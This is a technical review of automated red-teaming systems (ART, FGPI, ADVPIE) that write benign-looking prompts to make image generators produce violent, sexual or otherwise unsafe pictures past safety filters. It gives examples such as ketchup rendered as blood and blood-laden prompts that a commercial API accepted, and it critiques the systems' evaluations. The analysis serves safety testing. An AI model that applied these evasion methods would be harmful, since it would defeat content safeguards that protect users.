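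However, the volunteers had worked with DALL·E 2 and older versions of Stable Diffusion, and nobody revised their prompts for FLUX, while ART ran its full loop on the new model. The mix of harms also differs. Two image classifiers flagged 126 and 101 of the pictures from ART's sexual prompts, and 110 and 96 of the pictures from Nibbler prompts. They flagged far fewer in every other ART category. This suggests that the Nibbler sample leaned towards sexual content, where ART's lead is less than 4 percentage points and may be due to chance.

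Li and colleagues give examples for DALL·E 3 and Midjourney but no success rates, so their results show that the safeguards could fail but not how often they did. Prompts that ART had written earlier got past both companies' safeguards and produced pictures with blood, violence or crime, although Midjourney was stricter about sexual content.

Ma and colleagues later ran ART's released models unchanged to compare ART with their own system, ADVPIE. On FLUX.1-schnell, a faster relative of FLUX.1-dev, ART's success rate was 43.82% according to one automatic judge and 0.77% according to another. Three people rated a sample, and at least two of them agreed on a success in 5.5% of cases.

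### What the published transcripts contain

Li and colleagues list the critic's advice as one of ART's advantages, because developers can read it to understand how the prompt writer arrived at a prompt. They include three excerpts from runs, each with one piece of advice and the prompt that followed.

In the excerpt for violence, the critic makes ten numbered suggestions about things like lighting and camera angle. They would suit almost any prompt, and none mentions anything in the picture. The prompt writer then describes an angry woman with cutlery in her hands and ketchup on her face, although the suggestions mention neither her nor any food. The generator can draw the ketchup to look like blood.

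The advice in the second excerpt is more specific. The critic recommends replacing an envelope and a black-and-white colour scheme, but it isn't clear whether it found them in the picture or in the prompt. In the third excerpt, the critic picks out a logo design and a reference to social media, both explicitly from the prompt. The prompt writer responds with a fight between two pop stars, which the advice doesn't mention.

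The critic has also learned some unintended patterns. In two of the three excerpts, its advice opens with "ase", apparently the end of a truncated word. Both training examples printed in the paper open the same way. The printed example of Llama 3's advice also ends with a complete still-life prompt, which looks like the target prompt copied into what should have been general instructions.

The required length may also make the advice vague. ART's default settings make the critic write at least 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 400 words, even when it has detected only that the umbrella is the wrong colour. The three printed excerpts are a small sample, and they are shorter than this minimum, so they may leave out part of the advice, including remarks about the picture. But Li and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and none of them contains a new prompt that clearly follows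 from something only the picture could have shown.

### The ketchup prompt

Li and colleagues noticed that ketchup also stands in for blood in five of the 8,183 prompts in the meta dataset. They take this as a sign that the models "successfully learn such a relationship". If they are right, the prompt writer has learned a general idea and applied it to a new scene.

A simpler explanation is that the prompt writer probably reproduced a prompt from its training data, which came from Lexica. The FGPI paper opens with two harmless-looking prompts that lead to objectionable pictures, and Xu and colleagues state that they collected both from Lexica. One of them is the ketchup prompt. It has the same 25 words in the same order as the ART excerpt, and only the punctuation and a capital letter differ.

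Kangjie Chen and Tianwei Zhang worked on both papers, and Xu and colleagues used ART's meta dataset to build their own. Someone may therefore have taken the prompt from ART's output and later mislabelled it as a Lexica prompt. Li and colleagues released their datasets, so searching them for the prompt would show whether they contained it before ART produced it.

The training set-up makes recall likely. The prompt writer's correct answer was always an existing prompt from the meta dataset. There were 31,086 examples and 8,183 prompts, so each prompt was the answer about 3.8 times on average. Training went through the examples five times, so the prompt writer was trained to produce a typical prompt about 19 times. The sentence also came out intact at a high temperature, which also suggests recall, because a model has to give each word a very high probability to reproduce all 25 without a change.

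Li and colleagues point out that the two pop stars in the third excerpt never appear in the same training prompt, so that excerpt's prompt can't be a copy. The prompt writer can evidently combine familiar elements in new ways. Their counts for the second excerpt fall somewhere in between, because its prompt relies on a biblical name that occurs in 11 training prompts, nearly always as part of a pair of names.

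How often ART copies prompts from its training data is unknown. Li and colleagues measured diversity and found that ART's prompts differed from one another more than Curiosity's did, in both wording and meaning. That doesn't rule out copying, because a system that picked prompts at random from a large, varied gallery would also do well on those measures. Detecting copying would require comparing each generated prompt with the nearest one in the training data.

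A prompt copied from the dataset can still reveal a real fault if it looks benign and the target model produces a harmful image. But a developer could find the same fault by running all 8,183 prompts through the target model directly, without a critic, a prompt writer or 50 rounds. The loop is useful only to the extent that it finds prompts that aren't in the dataset, or more quickly finds the ones in it that work.

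### Whether the critic makes a difference

Xu and colleagues provide some evidence that ART improves on its training data. They ran 560 prompts from the meta dataset unchanged on Stable Diffusion 2.1. In 28.04% of cases, the prompt passed as benign and produced an unsafe picture. When ART started from the same 560 prompts, the figure rose to 50.89%, so rewriting worked considerably better than picking gallery prompts at random would have.

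The improvement could have come from the critic's advice, or from the prompt writer alone if training had taught it which kinds of prompt tend to work in each category. If the advice matters, a better critic should find more faults; otherwise, a developer could drop the critic and ask the prompt writer for more prompts.

Li and colleagues did not test ART with the picture withheld from the critic, or with the prompt writer working alone. Either test would have been simple to run with the models they had. A third test would give the prompt writer the critic's advice about a different prompt in the same category. If the success rate stayed the same, the content of the advice would be contributing little.

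Success rates for each round would also help. If each critique improves the prompt, later rounds should succeed more often than early ones, whereas the rate should level off almost immediately if the prompt writer is mostly producing typical prompts for the category. The published rates combine all 51 prompts in a run, so we can't tell from them which happened.

### Biases from the gallery

The prompt writer learned from what people had posted on Lexica, so it also learned whom they wrote about. Li and colleagues found that ART's hate prompts tend to be about particular countries and religions. Most of its prompts about violence and illegal activity involve particular races, and certain celebrities appear repeatedly in its harassment prompts. Li and colleagues don't name the groups or people, to avoid adding to the harm.

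Choosing a different category or adding more rounds won't necessarily correct this, because the keywords and the prompt writer's habits stay the same. ART might quickly find that a target model treats one religion badly, but could miss similar treatment of a religion that Lexica's users rarely mentioned. Li and colleagues are unsure whether the biases do more good or harm in a test. They warn that although biased prompts can expose harmful behaviour in the target model, these easy successes might also hide deeper faults.

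## FGPI: one model that both criticises and rewrites

Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration (FGPI) uses a single fine-tuned vision-language model that receives the prompt, the picture and the judges' verdicts, writes a critique, and then writes the next prompt. In ART, the prompt writer never receives the picture, and neither model receives the verdicts. Xu and colleagues, mostly at Wuhan University, presented FGPI in October 2025 at ICCV, a major computer-vision conference.

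### Feedback, guidance, rewrite

A run starts with a harm category, some keywords and a starting prompt, or seed. The target model draws a picture from the seed, and automatic detectors classify the prompt and the picture as safe or unsafe. If the prompt is safe and the picture unsafe, the run has succeeded and stops. Otherwise the model works through three steps:

1. In the feedback step, it describes how the picture matches or misses the category, and comments on whether the prompt passed the detectors.
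2. In the guidance step, it lists changes to the prompt and gives reasons for them.
3. In the rewrite step, it applies those changes and writes a new prompt of at most 50 tokens, in the clipped style that image generators handle well.

The next round starts from the new prompt.

Suppose the picture in the red umbrella test shows a woman in the rain under a black umbrella. The verdicts are "safe" for the prompt and "no red umbrella" for the picture. The feedback is that the object is right but the colour is wrong. The guidance is to give the woman matching clothes in one bright colour, and the rewritten prompt puts her in a scarlet coat, hat and gloves. A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so the critique can shape the new prompt.

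The verdicts indicate how a prompt should be revised, which ART's models have to infer. A prompt that passes the detectors but produces a harmless picture needs a stronger link to the category, while a prompt that the detectors flag needs milder wording. The loop also stops once a prompt succeeds, so further edits can't undo the success.

Stopping early has a drawback, though. The same detectors steer the loop and count the successes, so a single false alarm ends the run and is counted as a success. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the detectors check only whether a picture is harmful, not whether the harm belongs to the chosen category. A run aimed at hateful pictures can therefore stop at a violent one.

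### One turn or three

FGPI has two variants. In the multi-turn variant, each round is a conversation with three exchanges, one for each step. In the single-turn variant, a single exchange covers all three steps.

The single-turn model still writes its critique before the prompt, so comparing the two variants tests whether asking for the steps one at a time helps, not whether the critique helps.

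With ordinary seeds, the single-turn and multi-turn variants performed almost equally well. Xu and colleagues conclude that the single-turn variant is more efficient, since it needs one request per round instead of three. With 231 openly harmful seeds, the multi-turn variant was ahead by at least 7 percentage points, which is barely enough to suggest a real effect. Xu and colleagues attribute this gap to the small number of openly harmful prompts in the training data. Every training conversation also had three turns, so the single-turn format was new to the model.

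### Training conversations

The training data consists of 6,398 three-turn conversations. Xu and colleagues built them from prompts and pictures in three existing collections: ART's meta dataset, Adversarial Nibbler and Unsafe Diffusion. They used one procedure for prompts that had failed and another for prompts that had worked.

For a failed prompt, a vision-language model first describes the picture. The text-only model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then receives the description, the prompt, the category, the keywords and the detectors' verdicts. It writes the feedback, the guidance and a revised prompt, which are the three answers that FGPI's model learns to give.

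Llama identifies what made a successful prompt work and removes it, leaving a harmless version. An image generator draws the harmless version, and the detectors check the resulting image. The conversation can then start with the harmless prompt and end with the original one.

In the umbrella example, the backward procedure starts with a prompt about a woman crossing an open square in a downpour, which has produced a red umbrella. Llama identifies the rain as the cause and changes the weather to sunshine, and the generator then draws her without an umbrella. In training, the model learns to turn the sunny prompt back into the rainy one.

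ART paired prompts at random, so a prompt about a snowy lawn could have any red-umbrella prompt as its correct answer. FGPI's data fixes this by making the answer a revision of the starting prompt, with advice that describes the revision. In the reversed examples, the answers have also already worked on an image generator. Llama's own revisions of failed prompts might not work, and Xu and colleagues do not make clear whether they tested each one.

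The critique also depends on the picture, which it did not in ART. Let *s* be the critique, *i* the picture, *d* the description of it, *p* the prompt, *c* the category and *v* the verdicts. Llama writes *s* from *d*, *p*, *c* and *v*, so

*P(s | i, p, c, v)* = Σ *P(s | d, p, c, v)* · *P(d | i)*,

where the sum runs over all possible descriptions. If the generator draws a red bus that the prompt didn't mention, the bus can appear in the description and from there in the critique. A model that learns to predict the critique therefore gains by examining the picture. Anything the description leaves out is still lost, since Llama never receives the picture itself.

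This argument clearly holds for the failed prompts. It is less certain for the successful ones, because no image of the harmless version existed when Llama broke down the original prompt, and Xu and colleagues don't explain how they obtained feedback on that image. They also don't report how many conversations came from each procedure. ART's meta dataset contains only pairs that had already succeeded, so the reversed examples may well be the majority.

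The failures are also mostly of one kind. In 5,671 conversations (89%), the first prompt and its picture are both safe, and in the other 727 both are unsafe. Xu and colleagues list no examples of a third kind, a flagged prompt with a harmless picture, although it occurs in their tests. Judging by their totals, 17 of the 403 test seeds that failed on Stable Diffusion 2.1 were of this third kind, while 13 had both an unsafe prompt and an unsafe picture.

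The imbalance could weaken the link that the descriptions created between the feedback and the picture. If the right feedback is nearly always that the picture lacks the target content, a model can do well by writing that every time. A similar problem arose in *InterleaveThinker* (2026), a system that generates mixed sequences of text and pictures. Its critic, when trained on unfiltered examples, tended to give the same verdict whatever the picture's quality.

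### Whether the critique follows the picture

The supplement to the FGPI paper prints four full critiques, and in each the model evidently used the picture. One seed prompt is for a screw and a bolt with spots of red paint, but the critique describes a stylised red eye on a turquoise background. Another is for a line of black Morse code on white, but the critique describes three white objects on black. Neither prompt would lead a model to write these descriptions. ART's published excerpts contain no comparably clear case.

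In all four examples, a model could have written the new prompt without these observations, using only the old prompt, the category and the verdict that the picture was harmless. In a third example, the seed describes a young werewolf and a young gorilla in baseball caps playing a video game. The critique describes two characters playing baseball, but the new prompt has them playing a video game again. In the example with the red eye, the new prompt leaves out the eye but keeps the red paint from the seed prompt.

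The critique of the Morse code picture also begins by discussing "the generated image description", although FGPI's model receives the picture itself. This small flaw probably comes from Llama, whose comments the model learned to imitate. Llama had only image descriptions to work from.

Xu and colleagues cite the written reasoning as evidence that FGPI is explainable. They had GPT-4o sort the reasoning behind 500 successful prompts into the five families of strategy they had drawn up for the training data, mostly from the Adversarial Nibbler results. Only 12 cases involved any other strategy, and the most common family appeared in 298. The successful prompts were more varied in wording than the seeds, but the reasoning behind them rarely went beyond the strategies Llama had been told to use. Because GPT-4o classified the stated reasons, the count shows which strategies Llama named, and these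 may not be the ones that made the pictures harmful.

### Results with 560 seeds

The main test used 560 seeds, 80 for each of ART's seven harm categories. As in ART's tests, the target models ran without external safety filters, and one flagged picture out of five was enough to count as a success.

The table gives the share of the 560 seeds for which the single-turn variant had found a safe prompt that produced an unsafe picture by the end of each round. Round 0 is the unmodified seed. DeepFloyd IF is an open model based on the design of Google's Imagen.

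| Target model | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 30.7% | 53.8% | 78.0% | 91.4% | 99.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 28.0% | 47.1% | 76.6% | 89.3% | 98.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 31.1% | 53.0% | 81.3% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 41.3% | 66.1% | 87.3% | 95.9% | 99.5% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 38.8% | 68.9% | 85.5% | 95.4% | 99.3% |

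On Stable Diffusion 2.1, three rounds raised the success rate from 28.0% to 76.6%, or from 157 seeds to 429. Xu and colleagues report in their abstract a success rate of over 90% within five rounds. Four of the five models reached that rate, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 fell slightly short.

Harassment and illegal activity were the hardest categories on that model, with 49 and 50 successes out of 80 after three rounds, compared with 77 for shocking content. (These counts include a few flagged prompts.) After ten rounds, every category had at least 76. The early rounds are more informative, because developers can't see which model is safer or which category needs work when nearly every attempt succeeds.

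Because a run stops at its first success, the percentages in the table can only rise from one round to the next. The share of unsolved seeds that each round solves is a more useful measure. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the first rewrite solved 107 of 403 unsolved seeds, or 27%, and each later round through round 10 solved about a third of those remaining. On the other models, the share per round ranges from 31% to 50%, with no common trend.

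The seeds that remain after several rounds should be the difficult ones, so a steady success rate could mean that later rewrites are better than early ones. It could equally mean that any rewrite has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding, whatever the earlier critiques contained. Xu and colleagues did not compare the loop with drawing fresh prompts. FGPI's model receives only the latest prompt, picture and verdicts, so it has no obvious way to learn over many rounds.

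In a separate test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, larger pictures raised the average success rate after three rounds, from 76% at 256 pixels square to 87% at 1,024 pixels square. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger pictures show the content of the prompt more accurately. They may also be easier for the detectors to flag. How closely the generator followed the prompt made little difference.

For the openly harmful seeds, Xu and colleagues used a collection published with Groot. Single-turn FGPI succeeded with 71.0% of the 231 seeds, compared with 52.4% for Groot and 37.2% for SneakyPrompt, which alters fragments of a prompt until the filters accept it. Most of SneakyPrompt's failures occurred because the detectors still flagged 90 of its 231 prompts.

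### Two totals that cannot be right

In the multi-turn row of both comparison tables, Xu and colleagues list more successes with safe prompts than successes in total, which is impossible because the former are a subset of the latter. They list 428 with safe prompts and 424 in total for the 560 ordinary seeds, and 185 and 181 for the 231 harmful seeds.

The likely cause is that the columns for all successes and for safe prompts are swapped in the multi-turn rows. In the single-turn rows, the seven category counts add up to the totals for all successes, 436 and 167. In the multi-turn rows, they add up to the numbers printed under safe prompts, 428 and 185. If so, the multi-turn success rates with safe prompts are 75.7% and 78.4%, rather than the printed 76.4% and 80.1%. This correction changes none of the conclusions.

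### Running without seeds, and on DALL·E 3

FGPI can also write its own first prompt from a category and a few random keywords. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, this first prompt succeeded in 190 of 560 runs (33.9%), before FGPI had received any picture or verdict. The success rate rose to 51.1% after one round, 78.2% after three and 87.7% after five. These rates are close to those with seed prompts, so a developer doesn't need a collection of promising prompts to start a test.

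The test on DALL·E 3 used the same approach, with 20 runs per category and at most three rounds. OpenAI's safeguards were active in this case. Successes with safe prompts rose from 73 of 140 (52.1%) to 118 (84.3%), and refused requests fell from 17 to 9.

The average hides a large difference between categories. The count for sexual content went from 5 of 20 to 6 of 20, whereas every other category ended at 18 or more. Xu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's safeguards prioritise some kinds of content. The rules for the other categories are also less clear, and a detector that flags gloomy or tense scenes as harmful would produce the same pattern. The paper reports no human ratings that could distinguish between the two explanations.

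Of the successful prompts written for one open model, 70% to 88% also worked on another.

### Overlap between training and test prompts

The 560 test seeds come from ART's meta dataset, which also supplied part of the training data. Neither the paper nor its supplement mentions keeping the two separate, so some seeds may have been in the training conversations.

The extent of the overlap depends on how many different prompts the training conversations came from, which Xu and colleagues don't report. If half of the 6,398 conversations each came from a different prompt among the 8,183 in the meta dataset, and the seeds were a random sample of that dataset, about 39% of the seeds would also have been used in training. If a seed was one of the failed prompts in training, Llama would already have written a revision of it, and the model would have been trained to produce that revision in each of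 three passes through the data, so solving the seed again would be a weak test.

The run without seeds partly addresses this concern. The model wrote those first prompts itself, so there were no test seeds to leak, and the success rate after three rounds was slightly higher than with seeds. The headline figure therefore doesn't appear to depend on the overlap.

It is unclear whether the model writes new prompts or recalls old ones. In the reversed conversations, the correct answer is an existing prompt, often one from the Lexica gallery that was included in ART's dataset. The model could reproduce that prompt in a new run, as ART's prompt writer may have done with the ketchup prompt. As with ART, only comparing the model's prompts with the training prompts would show how often this happens.

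### What the training contributes

Xu and colleagues show that the whole system finds far more flagged pictures than the seeds do, but not which part of it is responsible. They report no runs in which the model works without the picture or without the verdicts, and none with the original, untrained LLaVA.

The only outside evidence comes from Kharlapenko and colleagues, who tried to reproduce FGPI in 2026. The FGPI paper links to a public code page, but they found no usable code or training data and had to rebuild the system from its description. They tested it only on nudity, against FLUX.2-klein, a newer image generator, behind OpenAI's moderation service.

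With the moderation at a permissive setting, the rebuilt system succeeded with 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) according to the kind of detector it had trained with, which is close to the rates Xu and colleagues report. The researchers then checked the same pictures with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using criteria and a cut-off they had tuned against people's ratings, and only 5 of the 75 prompts (6.7%) still counted as successes.

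Fine-tuning achieved little by this stricter measure. The untrained model produced a violating picture in 2.5% of attempts and the fine-tuned one in 2.9%, a difference too small to be meaningful with samples of this size. When the stricter judge also guided the training, the figure rose to 8.3%. The method can apparently teach a model something useful, but with weak detectors the model mostly learns to trigger them.

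At the strictest moderation setting, all the fine-tuned versions failed every time. Training directly against that setting was hardly possible, because 1,550 attempts to collect examples had produced only three confirmed violations.

These results don't show that the 76.6% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 is wrong. A rebuilt system may lack details that mattered in the original, Stable Diffusion 2.1 had no moderation service, and nudity was by far the original FGPI's weakest category on DALL·E 3. But those differences can't explain the gap between 73.3% and 6.7%, because both figures come from judging the same outputs.

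### One model or two

Li and colleagues had argued that a single model would need better training data and more parameters to both criticise images and rewrite prompts. FGPI supports at most the claim about data. Its one model has 7 billion parameters, the same as ART's critic alone, and it learned from about a tenth as many examples as ART's two models together. Those examples were better, however, because their advice matched both the picture and the revision.

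FGPI also succeeded more often than ART in Xu and colleagues' comparison. This is weak evidence that one model works better than two, because FGPI's model receives verdicts, stops when it succeeds, and was trained on different data. Any of these differences could explain the lead.

The main reason to use one model is that FGPI's model still has the picture when it writes the new prompt, so a vague critique does less damage than in ART. One model also takes less memory, and a tester has only one set of training data to maintain.

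One reason to use two models is that a model that can see the picture may rely on it too heavily when planning the next step. *InterleaveThinker* keeps the planner and the critic separate to try to avoid this. Using two models also lets a developer replace a critic that misreads pictures without retraining the prompt writer.

Some of the benefit of using two models may come from dividing the task. *APE* (2026) studies prompt rewriting to improve picture quality in ordinary image generation. Splitting the rewriting into several steps worked better than a single request, even when the same model carried out every step. Both FGPI variants similarly divide the task into three steps.

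It would take little work to test whether FGPI benefits from using a single model or from letting the rewriter see the picture. Its conversations already fall into three parts, so Xu and colleagues could train one copy of LLaVA on the feedback and guidance and another on the rewriting, then run the second copy with and without the picture. If the two copies matched the single model only when the second received the picture, access to the picture would matter much more than the number of models.

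Xu and colleagues suggest building the judge into the loop as well, because a vision-language model could check whether the harm fits the category, which their detectors can't do. That would help with runs that stop at the wrong kind of picture. But if the same model also judged the pictures made from its own prompts, a mistake in how it reads pictures would affect the critique, the new prompt and the verdict.

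Ma and colleagues went back to two models for ADVPIE in 2026. Their prompt writer is the same version of LLaVA, so it can take pictures as input, unlike ART's. The critic is a smaller model, Gemma3-4B.

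## ADVPIE: critique, scores and memory without training

ADVPIE (Adversarial Probing for Implicit VulnErabilities) gives its prompt writer a critique, scores and a record of earlier rounds. Ma and colleagues, at institutions including Columbia, Oxford and LMU Munich, released it in September 2026. They use LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B as the prompt writer and Google's Gemma3-4B as the critic, without fine-tuning either model.

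With ART and FGPI, a successful prompt may be a copy of a training example rather than a new one. ADVPIE's writer was never trained on ART's dataset, so it can't have memorised prompts from it, and it doesn't inherit the habits of Lexica's users. The drawback is that LLaVA has had no training for the task, so it can learn about the target model only during the run.

### What the critic returns

In each round the target model draws three pictures from the prompt. The critic assesses the prompt and the pictures separately, and each assessment has four parts:

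- a label, safe or unsafe
- a score from -1 to 1, where a higher number means more harmful
- the harm category that the prompt or picture falls under, if any
- a written reason

When the critic assesses a picture, it also writes a description. The prompt writer then receives the most harmful of the three pictures and the critic's assessment of it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt writer can't learn from the other two.

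FLIRT's scores are probabilities calculated by Q16 and NudeNet, whereas Gemma writes its score as part of a text answer. The answer gives a description of the picture, then the label, score, category and reason, in that order. The description can therefore influence the score, but the reason can only justify a score already given.

ART's critic and FGPI's guidance step both list changes to make, but ADVPIE's critic only gives a reason for its verdict. In the red umbrella test, the reason for a failure might be that the umbrella is black. LLaVA then has to work out the remedy from that reason and the picture. Unlike FGPI's model, it can't write out a plan first, because its instructions are to output only the new prompt.

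The writer may not see the critic's written assessment of the prompt. The input format printed in the paper has fields for the picture's description, label, score and reason, but none for that assessment. The writer does receive a general instruction to avoid openly harmful wording, an instruction neither of ART's models had.

An untrained writer sometimes replies conversationally instead of writing a prompt. In round 19 of one published run, LLaVA's output begins with a comment on the picture it has just received, then suggests changes to it. The paper includes the comment as part of the prompt. Most of the prompts in that run also stop mid-sentence, because ADVPIE limits them to 77 tokens for open models.

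### The best prompts so far, and the last two

Where ART's and FGPI's models work from the latest round alone, ADVPIE adds two signals from earlier rounds.

One memory is a stored list of the prompts that produced the most harmful pictures. A prompt qualifies if the critic labelled its picture unsafe, and the image score determines its rank. The writer receives these prompts as examples in every round, much as FLIRT's writer receives four examples. The ranking ignores whether a prompt is openly harmful, so an openly harmful prompt could rank near the top if its picture scores high enough. In the tests on open models, a filter discards such prompts in every round, which should keep most of them off the list.

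The other signal compares the image scores of the last two prompts, so the writer can see whether the latest change helped, which a critique alone doesn't show. Suppose the woman at the bus stop scored -0.6 and the woman with a black umbrella scored 0.2. The writer then receives the complaint about the colour and also learns that the rain was an improvement. However, part of any difference in score between two pictures is luck.

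Luck also affects the stored list. A prompt that once produced an extreme picture can stay on the list for the whole run, even if every prompt modelled on it fails. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (Chin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes ICER, a system that handles this differently. ICER also gives an untrained language model examples from a growing store, but it starts from openly harmful requests and tries to preserve their meaning.

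ICER counts how often new prompts based on each stored example succeed and fail, starting both counts at 1. In every round, it draws a random number for each example, with higher numbers more likely for examples with a better record, and uses the three examples with the highest draws. An untried example would still have a one-in-three chance of drawing a higher number than an example with three successes and one failure. Chin and colleagues use this method, known as Thompson sampling, to balance reusing successful examples with trying less-tested ones.

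ICER therefore rates an example by how useful it is to the writer, while ADVPIE rates it by how harmful the resulting picture was. Ma and colleagues don't compare the two rules, but in a test on one category, they found that removing ADVPIE's score-based guidance reduced performance more than removing the written reasons.

### One number for the prompt and the picture

A success needs a mild prompt and a harmful picture, so ADVPIE combines the two scores:

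*s* = 0.8 × image score − 0.2 × text score

A high text score lowers the total because it means the prompt is openly harmful. In the umbrella test, a high text score would mean that the prompt almost names the umbrella, and a high image score would mean that a red umbrella is plainly visible.

| Prompt and picture | Text score | Image score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild prompt, exactly the wanted picture | -1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
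| Mild prompt, partly the wanted picture | -1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Open prompt, exactly the wanted picture | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Mild prompt, nothing like the wanted picture | -1.0 | -1.0 | -0.6 |
| Open prompt, nothing like the wanted picture | 1.0 | -1.0 | -1.0 |

The second and third rows have the same combined score, although only the mild prompt could count as a success. Going from the mildest possible wording to the most open lowers the combined score by 0.4, and an improvement of 0.5 in the image score makes up for it. Ma and colleagues chose these weights because they expected a heavier penalty on wording to make the search too cautious. The combined score therefore can't enforce mild wording by itself, so ADVPIE relies on the separate filter.

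The paper is also inconsistent about the text score. In the formula, a high score means a harmful prompt, but the critic's printed instructions for prompts define 1 as completely safe and -1 as completely unsafe. If the software used those numbers without reversing them, the open prompt in the third row would score 1.0 and the mild one in the second row only 0.2, so the system would reward the wording it is meant to avoid.

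The software probably does reverse them, since fewer prompts passed the text filter when Ma and colleagues switched off the part of ADVPIE that uses the combined score. But that part also penalises words from blocked prompts, which could also explain the drop. The code is public, so anyone can check.

### Biasing the choice of words

ADVPIE uses the combined score to change how LLaVA selects tokens. Ma and colleagues call this technique Cumulative Adversarial Decoding. After each round, ADVPIE assigns the prompt's combined score to every token in the prompt, and it keeps a running average for each token across rounds.

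A language model gives every candidate for the next token a number and favours the highest. ADVPIE raises the number for tokens with a positive average and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. The size of the change depends on the spread of the candidates' numbers, so that it has a similar effect in any model.

Suppose "downpour" has an average of 0.6 and the numbers have a standard deviation of 2. ADVPIE adds half the product of the two, 0.6, to the number for "downpour". That makes the word about 1.8 times as likely as before, relative to a word that hasn't come up yet. Like ART, ADVPIE uses a high temperature (3.0). If the temperature takes effect after the adjustment, the factor shrinks to about 1.2.

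To avoid repetition, the bonus for a successful token fades as the token recurs. The paper doesn't define the count, but it is presumably the number of times the token has already appeared. In that case, half the bonus remains after two appearances and a tenth after 18. The penalty for an unsuccessful token doesn't fade, so over a long run the method should steer LLaVA away from words that failed more strongly than towards words that worked.

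This is a crude way to assign credit. If a prompt about a downpour, a square and a bus scores 0.6, all three words get 0.6, and so do "a" and "the". The words' averages differ only once the words have appeared in different prompts, which may take many more than 20 rounds. The method also ignores context, so "red" has the same average whether it described the bus or the coat.

Even so, it may help when a run starts badly. Every word used so far then has a negative average score, so unused words become relatively more likely and the search moves somewhere new. The stored list and the critique don't do this, because both keep the writer focused on prompts it has already tried.

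When a commercial service refuses a prompt, ADVPIE counts the refusal as a bad result for every token in the prompt, whereas FLIRT discards failed prompts. Ma and colleagues write that the feedback also marks the prompt as too explicit, but the input format they show for refusals contains only a note that no suitable picture resulted.

### Results after 20 rounds

For the main test, GPT-4o wrote 30 harmless seed prompts for each of 11 harm categories. Each seed started a run of 20 rounds with three pictures per round, for a total of 6,600 prompts and up to 19,800 pictures per target model. A prompt counts as a success if OpenAI's moderation service passes it and an image judge flags at least one of its three pictures. Unlike FGPI, ADVPIE continues after a success.

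Ma and colleagues ran FLIRT, ART and Groot for comparison. FLIRT kept its own handwritten examples but used ADVPIE's combined score. The table gives ADVPIE's success rates according to Gemma3-4B, averaged over the 11 categories, alongside the best result among the other three systems.

| Target model | ADVPIE | Best other system | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.83% | 50.06% | +7.77 |
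| FLUX.1-schnell | 58.71% | 49.34% | +9.37 |
| Safety-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 30.45% | 33.26% | -2.81 |
| Safety-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 32.52% | 29.97% | +2.55 |
| Stable Diffusion API | 50.45% | 40.14% | +10.31 |

The denominator appears to be every prompt written during the runs, including those the text filter rejected. The rates for the three other systems correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 600 per category on the safety-tuned models and out of 200 per category on the commercial API. Some of ADVPIE's rates fit neither total. For example, its 57.1% for self-harm on the API would be 114.2 prompts out of 200. The paper doesn't explain this.

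Gemma3-4B is also the critic that guides ADVPIE's search, so ADVPIE's rates here may be inflated. Its ranking doesn't depend on this choice of judge, because it also came first or tied for first when two other automatic judges and human raters evaluated the results, though often with much lower rates.

The two safety-tuned models come from *AlignGuard*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), two of whom also worked on ADVPIE. They generated matched harmful and safe examples and trained small add-on components to steer the image generator towards the safe ones. The success rates on these models are little more than half those on the two untuned models, but the tuning may not be the only reason, because the untuned models are also newer and produce better pictures. A fair test would compare each tuned model with its original version, but Ma and colleagues don't report results for the originals.

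On the commercial API, the success condition changes: a prompt counts as benign if the service accepts it, with no separate check of its wording. One published run starts from a parent using picture books to explain a visit to the doctor. Of the 20 prompts that follow, 17 mention blood, and the service accepted them all. Accepting them is a fault in the service's filter, but few people would call those prompts harmless.

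ADVPIE leads on the API mainly because it is consistent, while each of the other three systems did badly in at least one category. Choosing the best of those three for each category would have given an average success rate of 49.3%, almost the same as ADVPIE's 50.45%. ADVPIE had the highest rate in ten of the 11 categories, but in seven of those ten it was ahead by 2 points or less, which could easily be chance with about 200 prompts per category. In the remaining category, sexual content, ADVPIE succeeded with 15.5% of prompts and ART with 31.5%.

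None of these targets is as well defended as the leading commercial generators. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran several earlier systems, though not ADVPIE, against current services and counted only pictures that people confirmed as violations. Most of the systems' success rates dropped to zero or close to it. ART's original models had no confirmed success even on a local test set-up with strict moderation. The best result for RISE, Kharlapenko and colleagues' own system, was 13%.

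### What counts as harmful

The 11 categories include the seven that ART uses, plus deception, political content, public and personal health, and spam. *UnsafeBench* uses the same list and traces it to an earlier version of OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E. In this list, political content includes ballot boxes and protests, and health content includes the prevention and treatment of disease. OpenAI had business reasons to keep such pictures off its service, even though some, such as a picture of a vaccination clinic, are harmless.

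Some seeds already describe what their category forbids. One political seed describes people lining up to vote in a small town, and one health seed describes a cheerful poster about flu shots. A target model that draws these faithfully breaks the rule without any rewriting by ADVPIE. The FGPI paper lists a success rate for unmodified seeds, but Ma and colleagues don't, so it isn't clear how much of the 57.83% or 58.71% comes from rewriting.

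For the two safety-tuned models, the rates for each category show what difference the extra four make:

| Target model and categories | ADVPIE | FLIRT |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, ART's seven categories | 29.1% | 25.3% |
| Tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, the other four | 32.8% | 47.1% |
| Tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, ART's seven categories | 30.6% | 24.2% |
| Tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, the other four | 35.8% | 40.0% |

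FLIRT won overall only on the tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and that win therefore comes from the four categories in which "harmful" means the least. ADVPIE led in the other seven categories on that model too.

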